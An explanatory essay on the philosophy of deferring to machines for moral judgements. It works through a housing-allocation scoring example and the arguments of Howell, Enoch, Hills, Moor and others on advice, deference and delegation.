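# Deferring to machines on moral decisions with too many factors to weigh unaided

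## What deferring to a machine on a moral question means

A moral adviser is any computer system that recommends what someone ought to do. Some are scoring formulas, which turn facts about people into points and rank those people by their totals. Others are expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. The newest are chatbots, which people now consult about jobs, friendships and relationships. Moral questions often involve more considerations than a person can compare in their head, while a computer handles long lists easily. Philosophers disagree about whether people should therefore defer to computers. Some argue that a person should follow whichever judge is more reliable, human or machine. Others object to handing over moral judgement at all, and a third group thinks people should consult the machine but keep judging for themselves. Much depends on exactly what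 the person hands over.

### One flat, two applicants

Suppose a housing officer has one flat and two applicants for it. The council has listed eight factors that count for or against an applicant. The first three are medical need, overcrowding and time on the waiting list. The other five are risk of eviction, the children's schooling, distance from work, nearness to a carer and safety at the current address. The officer scores each applicant from 0 to 10 on every factor, with higher scores for stronger claims. Applicant A gets 9 on each of the first three and 2 on each of the other five. Applicant B gets 6 on all eight.

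An officer who considers only the first three factors finds A ahead, 27 points to 18. Adding up all eight puts B ahead, 48 to 37. The officer who stopped at three gave eviction and schooling no weight without ever deciding that they were irrelevant.

The full sum also involves a decision, because it treats every factor as equally important. The council may well think that medical need, overcrowding and waiting time matter more than the rest. If each of those three has a weight of *w* (how much a factor counts compared with the others) and the other five have a weight of 1, A's total is 27*w* + 10 and B's is 18*w* + 30. A has the higher total only if *w* is greater than 20/9, or about 2.2.

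| How the factors count | A | B | Who gets the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three only | 27 | 18 | A |
| All eight equally (*w* = 1) | 37 | 48 | B |
| First three count double (*w* = 2) | 64 | 66 | B |
| First three count triple (*w* = 3) | 91 | 84 | A |

A machine can do this arithmetic, and so can an officer with a pencil. But who gets the flat depends on whether overcrowding matters twice or three times as much as distance from work, and the arithmetic cannot settle that. Someone must choose *w*. Leaving it at 1 is also a choice, though an easy one to make without noticing. Adding up the scores is another choice, because a sum lets a strong claim on one factor make up for a weak claim on another. A council that wanted anyone in danger at home to go to the front of the queue, whatever their other scores, would need a different rule.

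### Advice, deference and delegation

If software adds up the scores and ranks B first, the screen may also show the whole grid. Suppose the officer looks at the five columns they had overlooked, sees how weak A's claim is on each, and gives B the flat for that reason. The officer has taken advice but has not deferred. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell 2012) defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis of someone else's believing it. Advice may prompt a belief, but if the person then comes to see the reasons for it, those reasons sustain the belief and the adviser is no longer needed.

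Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) illustrate the difference in *Rage against the authority machines* with two people deciding whether to go for a walk. One notices rain and can either tell the other or point out of the window. Either way, the other person learns that it is raining, but if they were only told, their belief is only as reliable as the informant. The same applies in the housing office. If the council finds a fault in the software next month, an officer who chose B because the software ranked it first no longer has any grounds for the choice, while an officer who read the grid can still use it to justify theirs.

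Landes and colleagues point out that people can learn from being shown the reasons only what their patience, knowledge and abilities allow. This limit matters a good deal when there are many factors. The officer can read eight columns, but with eighty might check every entry, agree with each one, and still not see why B comes out ahead, except that the numbers add up that way. An officer in that position understands each reason but takes their combined force on trust, which is somewhere between taking advice and deferring.

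Some designs make a machine's advice easier to check than others. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, used more than 200 rules to advise physicians on which drugs to give for bacterial infections, and it could display why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) used it as an example of a computer whose competence a physician could examine case by case, through its justifications, without knowing its overall record. A physician who read the explanation and agreed with it was taking advice, while one who skipped to the prescription was deferring, so whether someone defers depends on the person as well as the machine.

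Delegation goes further, in that the software sends B the offer letter and no person decides the case. Moor distinguished computers that people consult from computers that make decisions themselves. To the objection that people are really deciding because they use the computers, Moor replied that this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. That power comes from authority and position. Voters give it to a president, who still makes the decisions. A council can likewise give a program the power to allocate flats, and it gives up some control by doing so.

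An officer who signs off every top-ranked name without looking is a borderline case. This still counts as deference under the definitions, because a person could override the ranking, meaning set it aside in a single case. For the applicants, though, the results are the same as if no officer were involved. Moor rejected the general rule that a person must always keep the power to override. If computers drove cars far more safely than people did, and accidents rose sharply whenever people took back control, there would be a strong moral argument against letting people do so.

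People seem to treat consulting a machine differently from delegating to it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain with a questionnaire, then showed them how three chatbot advisers responded to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The participants then considered new tasks and chose which of the advisers, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was consultation and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so these figures show what people expect they would permit, and they may permit more once a tool is in front of them and saves them time.

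### Deferring in belief and deferring in action

An officer can follow the ranking with or without believing it is right. One officer thinks A has the better claim but gives B the flat because the software ranked B first. Another comes to believe that B has the better claim solely because of the ranking. Howell calls the first "active" deference and the second "doxastic" deference, from the Greek word for belief. He gives the example of a man with a shaky sense of style, who can wear whichever shirt his wife picks and have no opinion about it. It would be odd for him to assert that plaid looks great on plaid when he cannot see it himself.

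Howell is mainly interested in belief. In a housing office, action matters at least as much, because A loses the flat whatever the officer believes. Belief matters again when A asks for an explanation, because an officer who deferred can report only the ranking. Moor thought such an answer should carry no weight unless someone had rigorously tested the computer's competence.

Howell's definition needs a small adjustment to apply to machines, because it refers to someone else's belief, and a scoring formula probably doesn't believe anything. Widening the definition does no harm, since Howell's own central example is software, an imaginary phone app called Google Morals that answers any moral question typed into it. A person defers to a machine when they believe or do something because the machine recommends it, without seeing the reasons for themselves.

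The app illustrates a puzzle. Hardly anyone minds depending on a phone for directions, yet many people feel that something is wrong with depending on one for moral beliefs, even if its answers are correct. Howell calls this an asymmetry, and claims only that moral deference has something wrong with it that other deference generally lacks, which makes it worse, other things being equal. Deferring can still be the right thing to do. Young children have to defer if they are to become moral agents at all, a sociopath often should, and so should an ordinary adult in an emergency where doing nothing would be disastrous. The puzzle arises even when no machine or other person is involved. Someone with amnesia who learns that they used to think abortion wrong, and readopts the belief on that basis alone, seems to be doing something similarly odd. Howell explains the oddity in terms of virtue and character.

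### Facts, sums and weights

In the housing case, too, an officer could leave several things to a machine, and these correspond fairly well to the kinds of moral deference that Howell distinguishes.

The officer might rely on the software for the scores. It reads the medical letters and floor plans and returns a 9 for overcrowding. This is empirical deference, which means relying on an adviser for the facts that bear on a moral question. Howell sees little wrong with it, except perhaps where the stakes are very high. But a mistake about the facts can change who gets the flat, as can a change in *w*. If A's five low scores should have been 5s and not 2s, A wins the unweighted sum by 52 to 48.

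Or the council might set *w* to 2 and let the software apply it, in which case B wins narrowly. Howell calls this derivative deference, in which the adviser works out what follows from values already in place. In Howell's example, a believer asks a priest whether to lie to ageing parents about how well they did as parents. The believer holds that lying is wrong and also that one must honour one's father and mother, and cannot tell which should take priority. The priest acts as "a sort of moral calculator" and weighs the considerations using the believer's own values. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so the less the believer knows. The believer might know that the priest is using their values but not which ones or how the calculation works, or might not even realise that the values are their own.

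Unlike the priest's visitor, the officer may not share the values being applied, because the council chose the values in the formula. An officer who would have set *w* at 3 thinks A should have the flat. By giving it to B, the officer defers to the software about the total and to the council about what matters. Deferring to the council is ordinary obedience to an employer, and complaints about "the computer" are sometimes really about having to do this.

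Foundational deference means relying on the adviser for the values themselves. The software supplies *w*, or determines which factors belong on the list, and the officer accepts the result as the right way to rank people in need. Howell considers this the most troubling kind of deference.

The boundary between applying values and supplying them is clear in principle, but two things blur it in practice. One is that software may arrive with its weights already set. Suppose the council buys a ranking program from a vendor who has set *w* to 3, and nobody asks about the setting. The officer believes that the program is applying the council's priorities, but it is applying the vendor's, so the officer's deference is foundational rather than derivative.

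The other is that most moral advice comes in words, where there is no *w* to inspect. For each of their dilemmas, Park and colleagues had a language model write arguments from the same value to opposite decisions. For someone who puts family first, one adviser recommended turning down a promotion to spend time with the children, and another recommended taking it to provide for them in the long run. When participants picked which adviser they would rather ask, the most popular choice, at 40%, was the one that argued from their own values to the decision those values did not favour. The scores and weights in the housing formula determine the winner, but telling a chatbot to go by one's own values determines much less of the answer, and the chatbot's output fills in the rest.

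### Where the question comes from

Computer scientists and philosophers argued about this long before chatbots. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum held that computers should never do the work of a judge or a psychiatrist. He allowed that they might sometimes reach correct decisions, but always on bases that no human being should accept. Moor thought this confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may know little of local customs and still make better medical decisions than anyone in the village, and a computer may be very good at treating infections without ever having had one. Moor thought that how well computers make decisions was an empirical question, to be answered separately for each kind of decision.

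Moor did hold that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. People judge everything else by these standards, so they would have no further standard for checking a computer's choice of them. This argument does not rule out letting the software choose *w*, because a housing council does have further standards for judging *w*. It can ask whether a given weight leads to fewer children in hospital or fewer families on the street. Moor's rule bars a computer from deciding whether to aim at reducing suffering, but it leaves open who should set the many weights used to pursue that aim, and most of the practical disagreement is about those weights.

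Moor also saw that people can present their own decision as a machine's. For example, a company might announce that a computer decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when people chose the size of the cut and the rule for making it, and the computer only listed the fifth with the least seniority.

By 2008, developers had tried to introduce systems that gave advice on patient care, on entitlement to social benefits and even on ethics for medical professionals. The philosopher Blay Whitby proposed replacing the confusing moral questions these systems raised with a clearer one: under what circumstances, if any, would people accept a moral judgement made by a machine? Alan Turing had done something similar in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether they can pass for human in conversation. Whitby argued that people would accept a machine's moral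 judgement in some circumstances, and that computers were already making decisions of this sort, which made the practical problems urgent.

It is easier to study what people accept than what machines really do when they judge. But studying acceptance leaves out whether people are right to accept these judgements, and Whitby warned against concluding that computers should make such decisions because they already do. Whitby added that people seldom choose freely which moral judgements to accept, since authority, religion and social expectation largely determine what they accept. An officer whose manager tracks every override is in that position. Whitby also rejected the apparent impartiality of computers, writing that in practice they carry the prejudices of their designers. In the housing case, those prejudices could enter through a vendor's *w*.

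Whitby returned to the subject in *On Computable Morality* (2011), which treats it as given that machines already offer moral advice and even make moral decisions. Whitby separates the question of whether machines can do this from whether they should, but notes that the two overlap because some technical methods may be acceptable and others not. Conventional rule-based systems, for instance, may be more predictable than other kinds of AI. The housing formula is about as predictable as a moral adviser can be, and anyone who distrusts it can change *w* and see who gets the flat.

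## The case for following the machine

The best-known argument for moral deference is about following a colleague. In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) describes tending to go along with Israeli public opinion when fighting breaks out in the Middle East, and seeing the war as justified in principle. Within a couple of weeks, Enoch becomes much more critical of the war and ashamed of the earlier view. Alon, a colleague, makes the same criticisms from the first day. When another war begins, Enoch studies the facts, thinks Israel is by and large in the right, and has the deciding vote on whether to fund the war. Alon says the war is wrong, and Enoch concludes that the vote should follow Alon's judgment.

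The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Other things being equal, people must minimise their risk of doing wrong.
2. On this kind of question, the adviser goes wrong less often than the person deciding.
3. So, other things being equal, the person should do what the adviser recommends.

The first premise makes deference a moral demand as well as a way to get more answers right. If Enoch votes for the war and Alon is right to oppose it, other people suffer for the mistake, and Enoch could easily have lowered their risk of being wronged by deferring to Alon. In a summary titled *Moral Deference*, Enoch therefore claims that deferring to a moral expert is permissible, and sometimes admirable and even morally required.

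Critics of moral deference concede much of this. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, accepts that it can be reckless to refuse to defer to someone better placed to judge. Howell, who thinks deferring is always second best, accepts that people should perhaps almost always do it when working out the answer themselves would be very demanding, since they would otherwise be likely to do something impermissible. Knutzen questions how far the argument reaches, because the persuasive examples are single decisions, which the person can think through later. An officer who follows a ranking on every application, year after year, is in a different position.

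Enoch stipulates that Alon knows no relevant facts that Enoch doesn't, so this is not empirical deference. The evidence for Alon's reliability is a track record made up of Enoch's own later opinions. The example would work just as well if Alon were merely quicker to reach the view that Enoch reaches once calm, and deferring to Alon would then be close to derivative deference. Enoch wants the stronger conclusion that Alon is the better judge of right and wrong, and allows for other evidence, such as Alon's reliability in similar areas. Foundational deference would need evidence of that sort, because someone who takes their values from an adviser may never reach the adviser's view independently.

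Enoch agrees with the critics that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and tries to explain why by distinguishing two ways of caring. Caring about something *de re* is caring about the thing itself, while caring about it *de dicto* is caring about whatever fits a description. Someone who is angry that families are losing their homes is responding to what is bad about a war, whereas someone who is angry only that the war is wrong, whatever makes it wrong, is responding to a description. Roughly, Enoch thinks that the emotions that go with moral judgement concern the particular things that are good or bad, so Alon's word gives Enoch a reason to vote against the war but nothing in particular to be angry about.

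If this is right, any opaque evidence should produce the unease, including other people's testimony. Evidence is opaque when it indicates that an act is wrong without showing what makes it wrong. Other examples are a ranking on a screen and an amnesiac's discovery of their own former opinion. Enoch adds that the unease extends to questions of value outside morality, which fits Howell's example of the man who cannot see whether plaid goes with plaid. None of this gives Enoch a reason to vote for the war, because the people the war would affect have more to gain from his voting correctly than from his having the right feelings.

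### Advice between friends

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral deference is any more suspect than other kinds. The examples that make it look bad are strange, such as a man beside a lake who phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child if it means ruining an expensive suit. Real requests for moral advice are usually more like that of Tom and Sara, who are planning a wedding. Both families have offered money, but Tom's is richer, and the couple cannot tell whether it would be fair to ask his parents for a larger share. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Taking the friend's word seems fine, even though they may already know that Tom's parents would be happy to pay and so be asking about fairness rather than facts.

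Sliwa gives two reasons why the friend might be the better judge. First, the couple may be biased, because they will have to cover whatever their parents don't, so it suits them to think the request is fair. Knowing about a bias does not remove it, and people who try to correct for one may overcorrect. Second, the friend may be more skilled at telling fair from unfair. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, where doctors learn from long practice which white blotches are signs of disease. Both reasons also count against reconsidering the matter after hearing the advice, because a biased couple may talk themselves out of following it.

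It is disturbing that the man beside the lake needs to ask whether to save the child, but since he doesn't know, phoning a friend is the best thing he can do. Some critics reply that people earn less moral credit for doing right on someone else's word. Sliwa finds this an odd worry, like wondering whether a poor swimmer deserves full credit for calling a friend to jump in and save the child.

Sliwa's defence does not cover questions on which thoughtful, well-informed people disagree, such as whether eating meat is wrong. Someone who adopts one friend's answer to that question would have adopted the opposite answer from a different friend. The defence also does not cover people who let others decide for them. In another of Sliwa's examples, Maria has so little confidence that she leaves all her moral decisions to her husband, and she seems to have given up her agency. By these standards, a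 housing officer could reasonably trust good software on whether an applicant's home counts as unsafe. It would be much harder to defend letting the software allocate the flats on its own, or trusting its value for *w* if sensible people disagree about *w*.

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, takes on the objection that people who defer lose something valuable, such as an understanding of why an act is right. In the main example, a poor cousin from the country is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The host's flat is tiny. The cousin could sleep on the floor or at a friend's larger place, or the host could pay for a modest hotel. The host has no idea whether generosity requires paying for the hotel, and asks Gina, who is reliably good at judging such questions. Gina says it doesn't, and the host believes her without seeing why.

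Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better to understand. But if the host has tried and can't, the remaining options are to follow Gina, guess or do nothing, and none of them will bring understanding. The value of understanding therefore gives the host no reason against following Gina, not even one that other reasons outweigh. If the host could have worked out the answer, it may be fair to criticize them for not trying. But the same criticism would apply to a host who guessed, so Sreenivasan concludes that it has nothing to do with deference.

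This argument works very well when a decision involves too many factors for a person to understand, such as a ranking based on eighty columns. It is less convincing when the person could have understood them. An officer who could have understood eight columns but never looked at them has still let the applicants down, even if guessing would have been just as bad.

Sreenivasan also argues, less helpfully for defenders of machines, that it is easier to judge generosity reliably than to judge what to do all things considered, which involves every other virtue and the conflicts between them. Reliable judges of what to do overall are therefore scarce. Decisions with many factors call for this overall judgment, so good advisers are hardest to find for the decisions where people most need them.

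### From friends to machines

People usually want a machine's advice on moral questions because human judgment can be biased or unskilled. Ghanem's student essay, *Should We Take Moral Advice From Our Computers?*, adds the number of factors as another reason. People complain that practical ethics involves too many factors for one person to consider, but Ghanem argues that the same is true of weather forecasting and space travel, which computers have made manageable. The comparison is a little generous, since moral advice is harder to check than a forecast, which can be compared with the next day's weather. Ghanem would let users choose the values, and warns that such programs might draw people towards moral views that are easy to put into numbers.

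Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed an AI that would monitor physical and environmental influences on a person's moral decisions, alert them to their biases, and advise them on the right course of action according to their own values. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, describe the user of this system as ranking or weighting a list of values that comes with the program. If an officer trusts its warning that tiredness is making them harsh, they are deferring to it on a fact about themselves, which is empirical deference. Following its recommendation is derivative deference, because the officer chose the weights, *w*. But the programmers chose the list, so the system gives no weight to any value they left off.

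Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) give the fullest version of the proposal in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that people regularly fall short of their own moral standards, sometimes because they lack information. Someone who cares about the environment, for example, may not know which bin to put an empty cup in so that it is recycled efficiently. Bias is another cause. Racist intuitions distort some judgements made by people with egalitarian principles, and governments react more strongly to sudden dangers than to familiar ones. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they were more widespread. People also sometimes judge well but fail to act on their judgement.

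Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial adviser would collect the relevant facts and report which option best fits the user's criteria, perhaps with a ranking of the others. Few people could write down their moral principles, so the program might derive a set of rules from their answers to questions about what is right in various situations. It would give the same advice whenever the facts and criteria were the same. Giubilini and Savulescu modelled it on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in view at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth used this figure to explain what moral statements mean. The adviser is a practical approximation of it, except that it starts from its user's values.

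Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser mostly requires only empirical and derivative deference, but some of its features require more. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know what that involves could choose a version with criteria set by a Catholic expert. This person would know that the advice followed Catholic principles but not which ones, and that sort of ignorance troubled Howell. Giubilini and Savulescu would also have a panel of experts install "moral filters" to prevent the program from advising acts such as killing or stealing. A user who disagreed with a filter but followed the advice anyway would be deferring to the experts about values, which is foundational deference. A user whose values changed on the adviser's word alone would also be deferring in this way, and Giubilini and Savulescu hope that the adviser might one day persuade as well as advise.

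Hospitals might use something similar. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose building human morality into AI to help people avoid moral errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias. Their test case is the allocation of donor kidneys. Like the housing officer, a transplant team has to rank people with competing claims to something scarce.

All these systems would help a person judge. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) calls this "auxiliary" enhancement and contrasts it with "exhaustive" enhancement, in which AI replaces human moral judgement altogether. The philosopher Eric Dietrich defended an extreme form of replacement in *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2001). He argued that evolution has left humans with a strong tendency to do terrible things to one another, and that we should therefore build machines with only the better parts of our nature and then leave the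 world to them.

Dietrich proposes delegating every question at once, which Enoch's argument does not support because it compares two judges on one kind of question. The proposal also relies on people to decide which parts of human nature are the better ones, though Dietrich has just argued that people are morally unreliable. It exposes a problem for Enoch's first premise too. People who no longer exist run no risk of doing wrong, so the premise must depend heavily on the qualifier "other things being equal."

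### Does erring less settle the matter?

Suppose the officer and the software each judge the same 100 pairs of applicants, and one applicant in each pair has the stronger claim. The officer gets 30 pairs wrong and the software gets 10 wrong. These numbers are invented, though psychologists have often found that formulas combine factors more accurately than people do. Always deferring to the software would result in 20 fewer wrong decisions. But it matters to individual applicants whether the software errs on the same pairs as the officer.

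| How many of the software's 10 errors the officer also makes | Cases where they disagree | Software right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 34 | 27 | 7 |
| None | 40 | 30 | 10 |

In every row, the software is right in 20 more of the disputed cases than the officer. So an officer who knows only the two error totals, and nothing special about the case, has good reason to defer whenever the software disagrees. This is a strength of Enoch's argument. But in the bottom row, deferring saves 30 applicants from a wrong decision and wrongs 10 others whom the officer would have treated correctly.

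Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. The officer's mistakes might mostly involve applicants with almost equal claims and do one unit of harm each. The software might make mistakes that no person would, such as ignoring a note that a violent former partner has moved in next door, and these might do four units each. The officer's 30 errors would then do 30 units of harm and the software's 10 would do 40, so deferring would lead to 20 fewer errors but more harm. At these error rates, the harms are equal when a software error is three times as bad as a human one. In general, deferring does less harm only if the machine's error rate multiplied by the average harm of its errors is lower than the same product for the person.

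Enoch's argument can accommodate this, because it applies only when other things are equal, and they are not when one judge's mistakes are four times as bad. The obvious repair is to tell people to minimise the expected seriousness of their wrongs, not just the chance of committing one. Advocates of "moral hedging" already take this approach to uncertainty about morality itself. They hold that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should consider both the likelihood of each theory and the strength of the reasons it gives for acting. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney, 2017) offers a moderate defence of this view.

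The repair requires someone to decide how much worse it is to house a family next to a violent man than to mix up two similar claims. If it is twice as bad rather than four times as bad, the software's errors total 20 units and the officer should defer after all. This is a moral question, like the choice of *w*. An officer who used the software to settle it would be deferring about values, and would be relying on the software's own weighting of its mistakes to decide whether to trust it.

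Giubilini and Savulescu run into this problem with their filters. They admit that killing or stealing is occasionally justified, for example to save someone from starvation, and that their adviser would be unreliable in such cases. They reply that these cases are very rare, but rare errors can outweigh common ones if they are bad enough. Their better reply is that users would know the adviser could not help with such questions, and could decide for themselves whether to take its advice.

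An officer who defers to the software on some kinds of question and not others can make fewer errors than either would alone. Suppose that 80 of the 100 pairs are ordinary and 20 are unusual. The officer gets 24 of the ordinary pairs and 6 of the unusual ones wrong, while the software gets 2 and 8 wrong, so the totals are still 30 and 10. An officer who follows the software on the ordinary pairs and decides the unusual ones alone makes only 8 errors. Enoch's second premise is about *this kind* of question, and an overall error rate can hide the kinds on which the person is the better judge. To use the premise, the officer needs a separate error rate for each kind of case, but it is far from obvious how anyone would measure even the overall rate for moral questions.

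### An adviser with its user's mistakes

An adviser that works from a person's own values will also reproduce any flaws in them. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge a version of this that they call the bootstrapping problem, in which users would judge the advice by the same standards that produced it.

Consistency can even make a bad value do more harm. Suppose 20 of the officer's 30 errors are slips, such as missing a factor or getting a sum wrong at the end of a long day. The other 10 come from a belief that people who are new to the area deserve less. Applied strictly, this belief would give the wrong answer in 25 of the 100 cases, but in 15 of those the officer meets the family, feels sorry for them and sets the belief aside. Software that applies the officer's values makes no slips and no exceptions. It makes 25 errors, so it still does better than the officer, but newcomers now wrongly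 lose a flat 25 times instead of 10. If the belief had given the wrong answer in 35 cases, the software would have done worse than the officer overall.

Giubilini and Savulescu reply that their adviser would sometimes help people notice their mistakes. When advice seems clearly wrong, the user has to reconsider either the principle behind it or their own reaction. The goal is what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together. For example, the adviser might tell a utilitarian, who believes in doing the most good for everyone impartially, to give half their income to charity. The utilitarian might decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. Similarly, an officer who sees newcomers at the bottom of every list may start to question the belief that put them there.

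This is a good reply, but it works only if the advice is surprising. An officer who is comfortable with the belief about newcomers will find nothing odd in the list. It also requires the user not to simply defer, since someone who does whatever the adviser recommends has no occasion to revise anything. Sliwa's point about bias applies here too, because people who reconsider unwelcome advice may reject it when it is right. A simpler defence is that the officer would have the same values without the software, so the fair comparison is with the officer working without it, not with a perfect judge. In the first version of the example, the software still makes five fewer errors.

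Liu and colleagues argue that people don't have a settled set of values to enter. What people care about varies with the situation and changes with experience, and they are never free of bias and able to tell the program what they truly value. A user whose values have shifted may act on outdated advice before noticing. Liu and colleagues think people need this variability to respond to new situations, so they don't regard it as a defect for a machine to correct. They also expect users' values to conflict with the filters. For example, an adviser with a rule against racial discrimination might have trouble advising a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses.

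Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the program could ask which criteria the user wants to apply in each case. This would keep the values up to date, but the user would have to do some of the work the adviser was meant to save, and would be stating those values just when tiredness or self-interest may be distorting them. An adviser that corrected the user's values would have to get better ones elsewhere. Giubilini and Savulescu mention one possible source, the choices moral leaders have made in similar situations. A user who followed that advice on trust would be deferring about values themselves, and the argument from moral risk would then require evidence that the adviser's values were better than the user's own.

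## The case against handing over moral judgement

Even if the council had good evidence that its software ranked applicants better than its officers did, many philosophers would see something wrong with an officer who simply followed its rankings. They worry about the officer's understanding, character and skill, and about who answers for the result. A low error rate does not refute these objections, though it may outweigh them.

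### Understanding the reasons

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argued that most adults have good reason not to rely on moral testimony (someone's word on a moral question), even from an expert. People can learn from testimony that an act is right, but Hills thinks they also need to understand why.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, lists the abilities that make up this understanding. Suppose B should get the flat because B has substantial needs on all eight factors and A has them on only three. An officer who understands this accepts both the conclusion and the reason, and in suitable circumstances can:

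1. follow someone else's explanation of why B should get the flat;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. work out from the two applicants' needs that B should get it;
4. reach the right conclusion about similar applicants whose needs are not quite the same;
5. supply the reason when told only that B should get the flat;
6. supply the reason when told only the result of a similar case.

The conclusion must also be true, since nobody can understand why B should get the flat if B shouldn't.

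Hills compares these abilities to know-how. It is hard to learn to swim or ride a bike from an explanation, and people likewise need practice to develop moral understanding. The software might print a reason under the ranking, and an officer could repeat it to anyone who asked. But an officer who had only memorised that reason might not know how to judge the next case if the applicant had modest needs on seven factors and was in serious danger at home.

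Understanding helps people judge new cases correctly. Hills also thinks that morally worthy action, which is doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right, depends on understanding. Kant described two shopkeepers who give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and only the first acts worthily. Hills considers a third who does so because someone said it was right. This shopkeeper may have good motives, but is responding to what they were told rather than to what makes the act right.

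Howell disagrees. Someone who learns from a priest that lying is wrong can then tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. That looks like acting for the right reason, even if the person cannot explain why lying is wrong.

Even if Hills is right about moral worth, the applicants need the right decision far more than they need the officer to deserve credit for it. In a related point, Knutzen argues that Kant's shopkeeper should give a boy the right change because it is fair to the boy, and that the act has moral worth only because the shopkeeper does it for that reason.

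Hills concedes that deferring, though it usually falls short of an ideal, is not always wrong. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine. Some people who lack that virtue should try to do the same, but others would fail and should not try. In the same way, some people should exercise their moral judgement to improve it, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Peter, a character invented by the philosopher Karen Jones, may belong to the second group. He is committed to avoiding sexism but often cannot recognise it, so he has good reason to take the word of women who can.

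Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, holds that people should make up their own minds about a moral question if they can do so properly. That qualification matters most when there are too many factors to weigh. An officer facing eighty columns cannot properly make up their own mind, and refusing the advice would not give them understanding either, as Sreenivasan argued in Gina's case.

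Knutzen sees a weakness in this kind of account. If people should think for themselves because they might gain understanding, they have little reason to do so when they probably won't. People with less education would then have to defer more than others, which Knutzen finds dubious. This may well be dubious as a general view of morality, but for a decision with eighty factors, it seems right that the case against deferring gets weaker as the chance of understanding the answer shrinks.

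It also matters what the officer takes on trust. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, points out that people who take a dilemma to a religious authority, like the believer in Howell's example, already share many beliefs with their adviser, so they do not rely on testimony alone. An officer who has read the columns and agrees with the council's priorities is in much the same position when accepting a total. Accepting *w* itself is different, because a claim about weights can be purely moral. One of Fletcher's examples of a purely moral claim is that relieving pain is more important than promoting pleasure. An officer who takes *w* on trust can therefore know every factor on the list and still defer in the way that Hills objects to.

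The argument is different for officials. A has no particular interest in whether the officer's act had moral worth but can reasonably ask why B got the flat, and an officer needs the abilities on Hills's list to answer. Knutzen holds that people should be able to justify their actions to one another with the reasons they actually acted on. An officer who followed the ranking and then searched the columns for something to tell A would be giving reasons found after the decision. The council could instead send A's appeal to a colleague who understood the formula and could defend its weights, since someone in the office must understand the decision, but not necessarily the officer who made it.

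### What deferring does to character

Howell thinks that understanding is only part of what deference leaves out. In one example, Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the Google Morals app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad. Once he has the answer, he can explain and apply it as well as anyone. Another character, Ursula, is poor at giving reasons and cannot follow sophisticated arguments, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Although Urkel does well on Hills's list and Ursula does badly, Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks.

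On Howell's account, a virtue is a reliable disposition to act, feel and believe in certain ways, and the actions, feelings and beliefs have to be connected. Generous people give, believe that they should, and feel good about it. Testimony supplies the belief but may not bring the action or the feeling. Someone can accept on good authority that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still feel nothing when they hear it, just as they can accept that strangers' needs matter as much as their own and remain unmoved.

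Having to ask may show that a person already lacks a virtue, as it would if an adult had to look up whether suffering is bad. Someone who lacks generosity may, by deferring, do what a generous person would do and still not be generous. Even someone who has the relevant virtue doesn't draw on it in forming the belief or acting on it. Howell adds that a belief held on trust may not connect with the person's other beliefs, so conflicts between them are harder to notice. Over time, deferring can keep people from developing the feelings and habits that would make them reliable. Others may then find them hard to trust, because their praise and blame follow no coherent view.

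Howell locates the fault of moral deference in the person rather than the act, so deferring may still be the right thing to do. Hills replies that people who rely on their own intuitions can have the same fault. Someone might "just see" that helping the needy is right and yet not care very much. A belief from testimony might also fit well with the person's other beliefs and become a first step towards virtue.

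Howell's objection has much less force when the difficulty is the number of factors. An officer who cannot combine eighty scores has not shown a lack of compassion. Howell also thinks derivative deference does less harm, because the answer fits values and feelings the person already has. An officer who must rely on the software to determine whether children's schooling matters at all is more worrying.

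A professional who defers can seem to be failing at the job. Howell mentions a physicist who accepts a colleague's result without checking it, and a doctor who constantly has to submit lists of symptoms to a computer. Patients go to doctors for their skill, and looking things up is a different skill. Whether housing officers can do their job well while deferring on every total depends on what the council hired them to do. They can if the job is to apply a points scheme accurately and honestly, but not if they were hired for their judgement.

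Knutzen takes the middle position that there is a presumption against moral deference, which strong enough reasons can override. How people come to hold a moral belief matters less than how they keep it. Suppose someone believes, purely because a friend said so, that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong. It would be disappointing if the friend's word were still their only reason twenty years later, but not if they still relied on the friend for facts about where the foxes live.

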